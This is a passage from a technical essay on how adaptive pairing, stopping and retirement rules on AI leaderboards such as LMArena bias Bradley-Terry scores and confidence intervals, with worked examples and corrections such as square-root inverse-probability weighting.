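This kind of theory doesn't show whether real vote counts are large enough, but a simulation can. Chiang and colleagues ran one with 4 to 20 models and up to 100,000 votes, and the intervals had about the intended coverage. They drew the true scores from a distribution between 0 and 1 on the log-odds scale that puts half of them within about 0.15 of 0 or 1. The largest possible gap was therefore 174 Elo points, at which the stronger model wins 73% of its battles against the weaker one. The matches were informative, and the networks were small compared with a leaderboard of dozens of models.

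Twenty trials per setting give only a rough estimate of coverage. If the intervals were independent, the standard error of an estimated 95% coverage would be 1.1 percentage points with 20 models (400 intervals) and 2.4 points with four models (80 intervals). Intervals from the same trial share votes, so the real uncertainty could be larger. A procedure with 92% coverage could easily have passed in the smallest setting. Estimating one model's coverage to within one percentage point either way would take about 1,800 trials.

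A more serious limitation is that the pairs in the simulation were probably chosen at random. Chiang and colleagues don't specify an adaptive rule in their description of the simulation or in Appendix A, which repeats it to compare the sandwich with the bootstrap. They tested the active rule separately but measured only the width of the intervals, so they report no coverage for adaptively chosen pairs.

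Appendix A also includes a replay of real votes, in which both kinds of interval had 100% coverage. This is weak evidence because Chiang and colleagues widened the intervals to hold for all models at once and treated the fit to the full dataset as the truth. They acknowledge that this makes the coverage figure less meaningful than the simulated one.

### The switch to closed-form intervals

In July 2025, LMArena replaced the bootstrap on its public leaderboard with closed-form intervals based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators. An M-estimator minimises a sum of losses, one per observation. A Bradley-Terry fit is an M-estimator because maximising the log-likelihood is the same as minimising the sum of the negative log-likelihoods of the individual comparisons. LMArena's changelog lists no later change to the method up to October 26, 2026.

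LMArena found a close match between the old and new intervals, which is good evidence that the closed-form formula reproduces the bootstrap's results. The match is poor evidence that either method is valid under adaptive sampling, because both measure how much the scores would vary if the pairing ignored the votes. The bootstrap resamples each recorded vote together with its pair and never reruns the pairing rule, although different votes would have led an adaptive platform to show different pairs. The formula likewise treats the battles as independent draws from one population. The resulting intervals are still right for an adaptive platform if the stability condition holds, but otherwise both methods can be wrong even when they agree closely.

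LMArena began weighting battles in the same update. A weighted fit is not the maximum-likelihood fit, so the factorisation of the likelihood does not by itself justify it. The closed-form intervals do account for the weights.

### What the argument leaves unproved

The exact part of the argument concerns the likelihood for a single record. Coverage depends on all the records that might have occurred, and adaptive sampling changes how often each occurs. In the ten-battle example, a model evenly matched with its opponents finishes with seven wins and three losses 11.7% of the time under the fixed plan and 3.5% of the time under the plan that stops at the third loss. The fitted score is the same under both plans, but an interval built from it could have different coverage under each. *Conditional Information and Inference in Response-Adaptive Allocation Designs* makes the same point about trials: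 "only the likelihoods are the same".

The large-sample argument does not give the exact coverage for any finite number of votes. This hardly matters for a fixed design. For example, after 1,000 even matches against opponents of known strength, the textbook 95% interval has a true coverage of about 95.4%. For an adaptive design, the central limit theorem alone gives no comparable figure, so an operator would have to simulate the actual pairing rule with realistic scores and vote counts. If either condition fails, the theorem gives no guarantee even in the limit.

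The Bayesian version avoids these conditions by giving a different guarantee. A 95% credible interval contains the true score with 95% probability, given the votes and the prior. If the models' true scores were drawn from the prior, 95% of such intervals would contain them on average, whatever the pairing or stopping rule. But this is an average over all the scores a model might have had, so it does not guarantee 95% coverage for any particular model. Intervals can miss much more often for some true scores, such as those that put a model close to a cut-off in the stopping rule, if they miss less often for others.

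### How the sampling rules fare

If a platform's sampling rules depended only on the models' ages, as LMArena's extra weight for new models does, an analyst could treat the list of pairs as fixed and would not need martingales. The theorem requires the total information to be predictable, which it is if the dates when models arrive do not depend on the votes. Convergence of the sampling probabilities is sufficient but not necessary. The probabilities would never converge on Arena because it keeps adding models. Its changelog records additions to the text leaderboard on five separate dates between October 2 and October 22, 2026.

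The uncertainty rule of 2024 also does well, at least in the long run. For a pair with n battles, the rule's sampling probability is roughly proportional to σ / n^1.5, where σ is the standard deviation of one vote. A pair that has had more than its share of battles becomes less likely to be sampled, so the shares settle where each pair's sampling probability equals its share of past battles. This happens when the shares are proportional to σ^0.4. A pair in which the stronger model wins 90% of the time would then get 82% as many battles as an evenly matched pair. These long-run shares depend on the true win rates and not on early luck, and none is close to zero.

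Sampling rules based on scores make the stability condition harder to meet. LMArena's triple weight for the top ten still leaves every pair of models some minimum chance of meeting. In the earlier example of 60 models, two ordinary models would meet about once in 3,800 battles, which is rare but enough. The condition is harder to meet at the boundary of the top ten, where two models 2 points apart would each need roughly 230,000 votes before the gap between them exceeded its margin of error. That is more than three times the 72,000 votes of a heavily tested model in September 2026. Until then, luck helps decide which of them gets three times as many battles, so the amount of information about each remains partly random. The width of the ordinary interval does reflect the battles a model actually played, so a model left in eleventh place gets a wider interval. This supports the interval's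 width but not its centre, which depends on the same votes that decided the model's place.

Proximity sampling, as used on Inclusion Arena, gives models with distant scores zero probability of being paired. The win-rate estimate of Chiang and colleagues can't be used for those pairs because it would divide by zero. A Bradley-Terry fit can still work, because it needs a connected network of models, not a battle between every pair.

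Whether an ordinary interval remains valid under a stopping rule depends on what triggers the stop. Suppose a platform tests a model until its interval narrows to ±10 points. With even matches against opponents of known strength, this takes about 4,600 votes, and chance variation in the results typically changes that number by about four, so the test effectively has a fixed length. A rule that stops once the interval excludes the neighbouring models does not have this protection, because the length of the test then depends directly on chance variation in the estimated score.

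The argument is weakest for models retired because of their scores. When Arena retires a model because cheaper rivals outscore it, the model's sampling probability drops permanently to zero, which violates the required floor. Information about the model then stops growing, at an amount that depends partly on chance in its own results. Later votes between other models can make its old opponents' scores more precise, but they don't bring the retired model closer to the large sample that the theorem assumes.

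## The case that adaptive pairing biases scores and intervals

If Arena retires a model after an unlucky run, the model's score stays too low because no later votes can correct it. Rules that only reduce a model's votes have a weaker version of the same effect, because a platform that favours recent winners collects more votes after good luck than after bad. The effect appears even in a test with at most two votes.

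### A model that wins half its battles and averages 40%

Suppose a model's true win rate is 50%. It plays one battle. If it wins, the platform shows it a second time with probability 0.9, but if it loses, that probability is 0.1. The test then ends, so there are six possible records.

| Record | Probability | Win rate | Probability × win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, no second battle | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
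| Win, win | 0.225 | 1 | 0.225 |
| Win, loss | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.1125 |
| Loss, no second battle | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, win | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.0125 |
| Loss, loss | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.40 |

The expected win rate is 0.40, even though every battle is a fair coin toss. After a win, the second battle nearly always happens, and half the time it lowers the win rate from 100% to 50%. After a loss, the second battle could raise the win rate from 0% to 50%, but it seldom happens, so the win rate usually stays at 0%.

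Each individual vote is unbiased. The model plays 1.5 battles on average and wins 0.75 of them, so a platform that ran the test a thousand times and pooled the votes would get a win rate very close to 50%. But a leaderboard runs the test once and divides that run's wins by its battles.

### When the bias is negative and when it is positive

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that a broad class of adaptive sampling rules biases sample averages downward. They consider a rule that decides which of several options, each with an unknown mean, to sample next. Their theorem needs two conditions. First, if the rule would pick an option given its results so far, it would also pick it given better results from the same number of samples. Second, when the rule passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it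 picks. Under these conditions, the expected sample average of every option is at or below its true mean, with equality only if the number of samples does not depend on the option's own results.

In their smallest example, an experimenter draws once from each of two options and then draws a third time from whichever did better. If both options succeed half the time, each one's expected average is 0.4375 instead of 0.5.

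LMArena's triple weight for the top ten breaks the second condition, because a model that climbs into the top ten pushes another model out and so changes that model's chance of appearing. A more general result covers such cases. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for any sampling rule and almost any stopping rule:

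bias of the average = − Cov(average, number of samples) / E[number of samples]

The covariance is positive when a higher average tends to come with more samples. In the two-vote example it is 0.15 and the expected number of votes is 1.5, so the bias is −0.10, as the table shows. The formula holds because a model's expected number of wins always equals its true win rate times its expected number of battles.

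The bias is therefore negative when a rule gives more samples to options that are doing well, and positive when a rule stops sooner after good results. For example, if a platform tested an evenly matched model until its first win, the expected measured win rate would be 69%, since half the tests would end after one comparison with a 100% win rate.

Shin and colleagues identify a third source of bias: choosing which option to report after seeing the data. This pushes the reported average up and can outweigh the negative bias from sampling. As a result, a model chosen in advance can be underrated on average while whichever model ranks first is overrated, a form of the winner's curse.

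These results concern win rates, but a similar formula holds approximately for a Bradley-Terry score when the opponents' strengths are known. The error in the score, θ̂ − θ, is roughly S / I, where S is the sum of the surprises in the votes and I is the Fisher information. S averages zero under any sampling rule that cannot see the upcoming vote. Since S is roughly (θ̂ − θ) × I, that product must also average zero, which gives

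bias of θ̂ ≈ − Cov(θ̂, I) / E[I]

The bias depends on how much information a model's votes carry, rather than on how many votes there are. A pairing rule can therefore bias a model's score by changing how closely matched its opponents are, even if the model always plays the same number of battles.

### Ties and the shape of the distribution

Adaptive sampling can bias an estimate, which shifts the centre of its interval. It can also make the estimate's distribution non-normal, and the 1.96 used in a 95% interval is correct only for a normal distribution. Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, set out the stability condition under which adaptively collected data still give a normally distributed estimate in linear regression. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, restate this condition for an experiment with two options.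 As the data grow, the share of samples that goes to each option must approach a value that was predictable before the experiment began.

Zhang and colleagues show how a tie breaks this condition. Their experiment collects samples in large batches. The first batch is split evenly between two options. In the second, the rule picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the better one, given the data so far, within limits that keep both probabilities away from zero. If one option is better, a large first batch makes this nearly certain, so the probabilities settle at the limits. If the options are equal, the probabilities depend on which one happened to do better in the first batch. A larger first batch doesn't help, because the chance lead and its margin of error shrink together. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the options are equal, the estimated difference is not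 normally distributed, however large the batches are.

The same problem arises at the edge of a leaderboard's top ten. Suppose two models with identical true scores compete for tenth place, each with 3,000 votes from even matches against opponents of known strength. On average, the score of whichever model is ahead is 3.6 points too high, and the other's is 3.6 points too low. The leader gets triple weight in the next period and collects 9,000 more votes, while the other collects 3,000. The early votes then make up a quarter of the leader's record but half of the other's, so the leader's error shrinks more.

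| | Ahead after the first period | Behind after the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Standard error (points) | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Average error in the final score (points) | +0.9 | −1.8 |
| Chance that the interval lies wholly above the true score | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the interval lies wholly below the true score | 1.0% | 4.5% |

Each model is equally likely to be in either column, so its score is about 0.45 points too low on average. The score's distribution is not normal, because it mixes a narrow curve shifted up with a wide curve shifted down. If both periods were a hundred times longer, every figure in points would be a tenth as large and the percentages would stay the same.

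In this example, the interval still contains the true score 95% of the time, because the chances of a miss add up to 5% in each column. But a reader who knows which model is in the top ten also knows which way its interval is likely to be wrong. The 95% coverage depends on the platform ranking the models only once. In simulations with 25 batches, Zhang and colleagues found coverage below 95%, both for exact ties and for differences small compared with the noise. They also point out that for any batch size there is some real difference for which the normal approximation is poor.

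Their rule could skew sampling much more than LMArena's. Its limits of 5% and 95% let one option receive 19 times as many samples as the other, while LMArena's weights of 3 and 1 allow only three times as many.

### Evidence from school examinations

The closest field evidence comes from comparative judgement, a way of marking school essays. Examiners see two essays at a time and choose the better one, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their choices into scores. In the adaptive version, the software pairs essays that have done about equally well so far, because close contests provide more information. Examination researchers usually check the result with a reliability statistic:

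reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the estimated scores)

It estimates what proportion of the spread in scores reflects real differences between essays. Like a leaderboard's intervals, it depends on correct standard errors.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated the adaptive version and found that it can substantially inflate this statistic, and that even random data could produce a reliability above 0.8. Critics objected that the simulations did not resemble real marking, so Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested the effect with real examiners. They reported a reliability of 0.97 for adaptive pairing and 0.70 for non-adaptive (0.72 in the final version of the study). When examiners also compared every pair in a subset of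 the essays, the adaptive figure fell to 0.82 (0.84 in the final version). The non-adaptive scores agreed slightly better with the marks that the essay writers had received elsewhere.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, describe the design and reanalyse the data. The study used 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16. In the adaptive part, 18 examiners together judged each essay about 14 times, and the pairing moved gradually from random to the most informative pairs. In the random part, 16 other examiners together judged each essay about 13 times. The estimated scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 log-odds under adaptive pairing, 1.77 under random pairing, and 1.52 when all the data were combined, with about 31 judgements per essay.

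Adaptive pairing had stretched the scale about threefold. A reliability of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 4.65 imply a typical standard error of about 0.8. If the stretching was even, an essay one standard deviation above the average scored about 3.1 too high under adaptive pairing. That is nearly four standard errors, so an ordinary 95% interval would have missed the unstretched score by a wide margin.

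Part of the problem was the fitting method. The original analysis apparently did not penalise extreme scores, which matters when an essay appears only 14 times. But the penalty most often used in comparative judgement software reduced the adaptive standard deviation only to 3.76. Hamilton and Tawn also report that, because of the controversy, one company made its pairing less adaptive and another gave up investigating its own adaptive scheme.

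They also simulated assessments with known true scores. Each assessment had 100 items, and each item appeared once in each of 20 rounds. Pairs were either random or chosen by the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, which pairs items with the same or nearly the same number of wins. With 1,000 assessments per setting, random pairing gave little bias under any of the four penalties they tried. Swiss pairing made strong items look too strong and weak ones too weak, and only one of the penalties reduced this bias by much. Estimating the bias by re-running the pairing rule on simulated results, and then subtracting it, removed nearly all of it.

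Every item appears equally often in these simulations, so differences in the number of votes cannot be the cause of the bias. Hamilton and Tawn's explanation is that when two strong items meet, one must win, and the fit then gives the winner a very high score for beating a strong rival. With few comparisons, such results are more common under adaptive pairing.

A tournament of four equally strong models shows the same effect on the error bars. Each model plays two matches of 100 battles, and each match measures the gap between two models with a standard error of 35 points. In the first round A plays B and C plays D. The platform then pairs winner with winner and loser with loser. The ordinary formula gives each model's score, measured from the average of the four, a standard error of 19 points. The actual standard deviation is 21 points, so a 95% interval would cover the true score roughly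 93% of the time. A lucky first-round winner never plays the loser of the other match, a pairing that would have tended to correct the error. If the platform paired winners with losers instead, the standard deviation would be 17 points, and the ordinary interval would be too wide.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to leaderboards. Arena's models have thousands of votes each, while the essays had about 14 judgements each, and most of a new model's opponents already have well-established scores. The school results apply better to a new arena, or to a category with few votes, than to Arena's main board.

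### Which way each arena rule pushes a score

The covariance formulas give the direction of the bias for each kind of rule platforms use. The size of the bias depends on the details, so unless otherwise noted, the figures in the table come from simple cases with even matches against opponents of known strength.

| Rule | Effect of good luck | Direction of the bias | Size in a simple case |
|---|---|---|---|
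| Extra weight for new models until 3,000 votes | None | None | 0 |
| Triple weight for the top ten | More votes | Score too low | −0.45 points for two tied models |
| Favour the pair whose interval would shrink most | Fewer votes if the pair becomes more lopsided | Win rate too far from 50% | 0.16 percentage points for a 90–10 pair with 100 votes |
| End the test once the interval clears the neighbours | Fewer votes if it moves the score away from them | Score too far from the neighbours | +1.8 points for a model truly 18 points ahead |
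| End the test at a set interval width | Almost none | Almost none | Close to 0 |
| Retire models that rivals outscore | More votes | Score too low | −2.3 points for a model at the cut-off |
| Pair models with similar scores | Stronger opponents | Scores too spread out | Standard deviation of 21 points instead of 19 in the four-model tournament |

Under the 2024 uncertainty rule, a pair's long-run number of battles depends slightly on how lopsided its results are. If the stronger model's observed win rate in a 90–10 pair rises by one percentage point, the pair's share of battles falls by about 1.8%. The resulting bias in the win rate is about 0.16 / n, where n is the pair's number of votes. At 100 votes, the bias is 0.16 percentage points and the standard error is 3.0 percentage points.

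The figure for ending a test early assumes that the platform checks the results once, at 1,500 votes, and continues to 3,000 if the interval still includes the neighbour's score. A model that is truly 18 points ahead has about an even chance of stopping at 1,500. If it stops, its score is on average 7.2 points too high. If it continues, its score at 1,500 votes is on average 7.2 points too low, and the next 1,500 votes halve that error to 3.6 points. The average bias across the two outcomes is +1.8 points. Checking more often changes this figure and creates a separate problem with the error rate.

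Retirement produces the largest bias in the table. Suppose a platform reviews a model at 3,000 votes and retires it if its score is below a cut-off that happens to equal its true score. Half the time, the model is retired with a score that is on average 5.1 points too low. Otherwise it stays, and its average error shrinks from +5.1 points to +0.5 by 30,000 votes.

Coverage is worst for models somewhat better than the cut-off. At 3,000 votes, the margin of error is about 12 points. A model whose true score is 12 points above the cut-off has a 2.5% chance of being retired through bad luck, and its final interval then lies entirely below its true score. If it stays and collects many more votes, its interval still misses about 5% of the time. Overall, the interval misses 7.4% of the time, so coverage is 92.6%. For a model 12 points below the cut-off, coverage is about 97.4%, because if it is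 lucky enough for its interval to lie above its true score at 3,000 votes, it stays, and the additional votes usually correct the error.

Pairing models with similar scores has little effect on the bias if the opponents' strengths are well known. A lucky model faces opponents that are too strong for it, and an unlucky one faces opponents that are too weak. Both mismatches reduce the information by about the same amount, so the covariance is close to zero. The stretching appears when the opponents' scores are also uncertain, as in the tournament of four, so it mainly concerns platforms such as Inclusion Arena and CoArena while their models have few votes.

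### The reply that the bias is too small to matter

The argument for ordinary intervals is that this bias shrinks faster than the standard error if the platform responds gradually to the score. Luck moves a score by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of votes, and that movement changes the amount of information by a fraction that also shrinks as 1/√n. The bias is roughly the product of the two, so it shrinks as 1/n, while the standard error shrinks as 1/√n. For the 90–10 pair, the bias is about 5% of the standard error at 100 votes and 0.5% at 10,000.

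The argument also holds for a sharp rule such as the top-ten weight, as long as the models on either side of the cutoff differ in true strength. If the true gap is 10 points, the weaker model is ahead 13% of the time when each model has 3,000 votes, but only about 0.02% of the time when each has 30,000. After that, luck has almost no influence on which model gets the extra battles.

The argument fails for models that are tied or too close for the votes to separate, as models around tenth place on Arena's main board usually are. Even a tiny lucky lead triples the weight, so the bias shrinks only as fast as the standard error does. But the bias has little effect on coverage. In the example of two tied models, it is between a tenth and a seventh of the standard error. Shifting the centre of a normal 95% interval by a tenth of a standard error reduces its coverage to 94.9%, and a shift of half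 a standard error reduces it to 92.1%.

Rules that stop sampling a model altogether are more damaging, as simulations by Nie and colleagues illustrate. They compared a rule that always samples the option with the best average so far with a version that picks at random 10% of the time. The random picks made the bias essentially disappear in long experiments. Without them, the rule never returned to options that had started badly, and the bias was still about −0.2 after 1,000 samples, when a single result had a standard deviation of 1. On an arena, the minimum weight of 1 has the same role as the random picks, and a retired model loses that weight.

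The bias is therefore a minor problem for an established model that stays on the platform, and a more serious one for retired models, tests that end early and new arenas that match models by score. None of the simulations behind these conclusions measures coverage for a Bradley-Terry leaderboard with adaptive pairing. Chiang and colleagues measured coverage but did not describe an adaptive rule. Zhang and colleagues used adaptive rules but estimated the difference between two averages. Hamilton and Tawn combined adaptive pairing with Bradley-Terry scores but measured bias and average error. They plot 95% intervals for one simulated Swiss tournament and give no coverage rate.

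## Corrections that use recorded sampling probabilities

A platform that records the sampling probability of every battle can correct many of the problems that adaptive sampling causes. The corrections in this section suit a leaderboard that people read once, at a time fixed in advance. Some remove the bias in a score, and others make the interval around it reliable.

### Dividing each vote by its chance of appearing

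Inverse-probability weighting counts a vote more heavily if its battle was unlikely to happen. In the earlier two-vote example, a model with a 50% chance of winning each battle has an observed win rate of 40% on average, because a second battle follows a win with probability 0.9 and a loss with probability 0.1. The weighted estimate counts each win as 1 divided by the battle's probability, then divides the total by two, the maximum number of battles, even if only one took place.

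| Record | Probability | Raw win rate | Weighted estimate | Probability × weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win, no second battle | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Win, win | 0.225 | 1 | 1.056 | 0.2375 |
| Win, loss | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1125 |
| Loss, no second battle | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, win | 0.025 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.125 |
| Loss, loss | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.50 |

The average is now 0.50, and the first result no longer affects the second battle's expected contribution. That contribution is 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 / 0.9) = 0.5 after a first win and 0.1 × 0.5 × (1 / 0.1) = 0.5 after a first loss.

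The fixed divisor matters as much as the weights. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) points out that the number of battles, which is the divisor in a raw win rate, can be correlated with luck, and that a fixed divisor avoids this problem. An analyst who keeps the weights but divides by the sum of the weights gets an average of 0.404, only slightly better than the raw 0.40.

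The correction makes the estimate less precise. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.83, about twice the raw win rate's 0.42, and one record in forty produces an estimated win rate of 500%. In this tiny test, the raw win rate is biased but is off by 37.5 percentage points on average, compared with 47.5 for the weighted estimate.

### The weighted estimates of 2024

Chiang and colleagues proposed a win-rate estimate for the platform (equation 4 of their paper) that makes the same calculation for each pair of models, with the platform's total number of battles as the fixed divisor. The estimate is exactly unbiased under any adaptive rule that always gives the pair some chance of appearing, but it can be much less precise than the raw win rate, even when every pair has an equal chance. With 50 models and 240,000 votes, each of the 1,225 pairs appears about 196 times. For an even match, the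 standard error is 3.6 percentage points for the raw win rate and 5.1 for the weighted estimate. The weighted estimate divides by the expected 196 appearances, so a pair that happens to appear 210 times gets an inflated win rate. If one model wins 90% of the time, the raw standard error is 2.1 points. The weighted one is 6.8 points if the analyst counts the stronger model's wins and 2.3 if the analyst counts the weaker model's.

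For the scores, equation 7 of the paper weights the Bradley-Terry fit. The fitted scores maximise

Σ [ yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ] / P(aₜ)

where yₜ is 1 if the first model in the pair wins and pₜ is its predicted chance of winning. For a model with a single opponent, the fitted chance of winning is Σ(yₜ / P) / Σ(1 / P). This is the version that divides by the total weight, so it isn't exactly unbiased. With thousands of battles and a floor under the probabilities, the total weight settles close to its expected value and the remaining bias becomes negligible, provided each vote's weight uses the probability at the time of that battle. Equation 7 instead gives each pair a single probability P(a). Chiang and colleagues wanted the weights for another purpose, to make every pair of models count equally in the score.

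### Weights that steady the variance

Removing the bias does not make the usual interval correct. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two options that have the same average outcome. An experimenter chooses between them at random for the first 500,000 of a million draws, then gives 90% of the rest to whichever looks better. The raw average of each option tends to be too low. The inverse-probability weighted average is unbiased, but even after a million draws its distribution is not normal, as the usual interval assumes.

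This happens because luck now changes the estimate's variance. A weighted draw has a variance proportional to 1/e, where e is its sampling probability. In the first half, 1/e is 2. In the second half, it is 1.1 for an option that started well and 10 for one that started badly. Over both halves, 1/e averages 1.6 in the lucky case and 6 in the unlucky one, so the standard error is nearly twice as large in the unlucky case. The estimates therefore come from a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one. A floor on the sampling probabilities does not prevent this, since no probability in the example falls below 10%.

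Hadad and colleagues make two changes. They first replace the weighted vote with

Γₜ = m̂ₜ + (yₜ − m̂ₜ) / eₜ if the option appeared, and Γₜ = m̂ₜ if it did not

where m̂ₜ is a guess at the option's average based on earlier data. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but not biased. In the two-vote example, a guess of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation from 0.83 to 0.64.

They then average these values with a second set of weights, hₜ:

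Q̂ = Σ hₜΓₜ / Σ hₜ, with estimated variance Σ hₜ²(Γₜ − Q̂)² / (Σ hₜ)²

The simplest choice makes hₜ proportional to √eₜ. The variance of Γₜ is roughly σ² / eₜ, where σ² is the variance of one outcome, so hₜ² times that variance is roughly the same at every step, whatever the probability was. The total variance of the numerator therefore no longer depends on chance, and the estimate divided by its standard error is approximately normal in large samples even if the probabilities never settle. The estimate has a small bias because the divisor Σ hₜ is random again, but the bias disappears as the data grow. In the two-vote example, the estimate averages 0.44 and has a standard deviation of 0.45.

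Hadad and colleagues tested these estimators in 100,000 simulated experiments per setting. Each experiment had three options with known averages and used Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best given the data so far. They lowered the minimum sampling probability as each experiment went on.

- Ordinary intervals around the raw average had severe under-coverage when the options were equal or nearly equal.
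- The unbiased estimator without the second set of weights had large errors and wide intervals.
- The adaptively weighted estimators had roughly correct coverage, even for a clearly inferior option with only about 50 observations out of 100,000.

The raw average still often had the smallest average error, particularly when the options differed clearly. An operator who only wants the best estimate of a score may therefore prefer to keep the raw average and correct only the interval.

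The theorem requires known sampling probabilities that do not shrink too fast and an end date chosen in advance. It covers averages, which on an arena means the win rate of each pair of models, but a leaderboard publishes scores that each depend on many pairs.

### Square-root weights for Bradley-Terry scores

*Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) extends the same idea to fitted models, including logistic regression, the family that contains the Bradley-Terry model. The method multiplies each vote's log-likelihood by the square root of an inverse-probability weight.

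Let r(a) be a reference probability for each pair, which the analyst fixes without looking at the votes. Equal chances for all pairs are the obvious choice. For a Bradley-Terry model, the weight and the fitted scores are

Wₜ = √( r(aₜ) / Pₜ(aₜ) )

θ̂ = the scores that maximise Σ Wₜ [ yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ]

At the maximum, each model's weighted wins equal its weighted predicted wins. To see why the square root is the right power, let xₐ be a list with +1 for the first model in pair a, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. The slope of the weighted log-likelihood at the true scores is Σ Wₜ(yₜ − pₜ)x, with x taken for the pair in battle t. Given the past, the variance of one term is

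Σ over pairs a of [ Pₜ(a) × (r(a) / Pₜ(a)) × pₐ(1 − pₐ) xₐxₐᵀ ] = Σ over pairs a of [ r(a) pₐ(1 − pₐ) xₐxₐᵀ ] = G

The sampling probability cancels, so each term has the same variance matrix G regardless of how the earlier votes fell. The weights therefore give the slope the kind of stability that adaptive sampling would otherwise break. With full inverse-probability weights, one factor of 1/Pₜ(a) would remain, and the variance would again depend on the earlier votes.

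For one new model against opponents of known strength, the standard error closely resembles the sandwich formula:

SE = √( Σ Wₜ²(yₜ − p̂ₜ)² ) / Σ Wₜ p̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ)

In the earlier example, two tied models compete for tenth place. Each has 3,000 votes, and then the leader gets triple sampling weight and collects 9,000 more while the other collects 3,000. Inverse-probability weighting gives each of the leader's later votes a third of the usual weight, and square-root weighting gives each 1/√3, or about 0.58, of the usual weight. The errors and intervals are in Elo points.

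| Weights | Average error if ahead | Average error if behind | Average bias | 95% interval if ahead | Intervals wholly above / below the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.9 | −1.8 | −0.45 | ±6.2 | 2.3% / 2.7% |
| Inverse probability | +1.8 | −1.8 | 0 | ±7.2 | 2.6% / 2.4% |
| Square root | +1.3 | −1.8 | −0.24 | ±6.4 | 2.5% / 2.5% |

If the model is behind, the interval is ±8.8 in all three cases. Square-root weights leave half the bias in the score, but the interval then misses equally often on each side, and the leader's interval is only 0.2 points wider. The differences are slight because triple weight is a mild rule. Under any of the weights, a reader who knows the ranking can still infer which way an interval is more likely to miss. With square-root weights, the interval of the model that was ahead lies wholly above the true score 4.5% of the time and wholly below it 0.5%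 of the time.

Weighting matters more when the sampling rule adapts more strongly. Zhang and colleagues simulated a choice between two equally good actions with yes-or-no outcomes, where Thompson sampling could move each action's probability anywhere between 5% and 95%. They computed 90% confidence regions for the parameters of a logistic regression in 5,000 simulated experiments. The regions from the ordinary fit contained the true parameters significantly less than 90% of the time, and more data did not fix this. The weighted fit gave very reliable coverage.

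Two obstacles stand between this result and a leaderboard's error bars. One is that the theorem guarantees a joint region for all the scores, not an interval for each. The region contains every list of scores θ for which

T (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ A G⁻¹ A (θ̂ − θ) ≤ χ²

where A is the weighted information per battle and χ² is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per free score. The error in one model's score is a blend of surprises from the whole network, and A determines the blend. Because A still depends on luck, the error need not be normal even though the slope is. Zhang and colleagues get a guaranteed interval for one parameter by taking the full extent of the region in that direction. With 50 models there are 49 free scores, so the multiplier is √66.3, or 8.1, instead of 1.96, and the intervals are about four times as wide. In their simulations, regions computed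 without this precaution also performed well, but no theorem covers them. A single new model against well-established opponents avoids the problem, because there is only one free score.

The theorem also assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula is right for every pair. If it is wrong for some pairs, the differences between their actual and predicted results do not average zero, and the weights cannot correct this.

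An analyst can limit the variance that weighting adds by choosing reference probabilities close to the ones the platform used. The reference probabilities may change over time, as long as they don't depend on how people vote. For LMArena's 2025 rules, the reference could include the extra sampling weight for new models, which depends on their vote counts, and leave out the extra weight for the top ten. The correction would then adjust mainly for the part of the rule that depends on scores.

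### Decorrelation

Weighting fails when a platform picks its pairs without randomness, because the chosen pair has probability one and every other pair has probability zero. In Inclusion Arena's placement matches, for example, a new model faces the model in the middle of the remaining range. *Accurate Inference for Adaptive Linear Models* (2017) gives this problem as a reason to avoid sampling probabilities, and proposes a method for linear regression called W-decorrelation.

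The method starts with the ordinary least-squares estimate and adds a weighted sum of its residuals:

β̂ᵈ = β̂ + W(y − Xβ̂)

Here X contains the inputs and y the outcomes. The method builds W one column at a time, in the order in which the observations arrived, using only the inputs up to that point:

wᵢ = (I − Wᵢ₋₁Xᵢ₋₁ᵀ) xᵢ / (λ + ‖xᵢ‖²)

For a single average, such as one pair's win rate, the k-th vote gets a weight of (1 / (1 + λ)) × (λ / (1 + λ))^(k − 1). The weights don't depend on the results, and they shrink with every vote, so the early votes count most. The platform collected those when it had few results to base its sampling on.

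A larger λ allows a narrower interval but leaves more of the raw average's error in place. With λ = 1,000 and 3,000 votes, about 5% of that error remains in the corrected average, and the interval is 22% wider than the ordinary one. If λ stays at 1,000, the interval never becomes narrower than an ordinary interval from about 2,000 votes, even if the pair collects 100,000. To choose λ, the analyst needs a lower bound on how much the platform explores.

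Zhang and colleagues compared decorrelation with their own method in a simulation with continuous outcomes. Decorrelation's coverage was very sensitive to its tuning parameters, and its confidence regions were significantly larger. They also note that decorrelation doesn't apply to logistic regression, so it can't be used for Bradley-Terry scores. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) continued this line of work and proved a lower bound as a baseline for comparing estimators, again for linear models. Square-root weighting is therefore the most promising of these corrections for a leaderboard, and it requires the recorded sampling probabilities.

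### Does Arena's reweighting keep scores unbiased?

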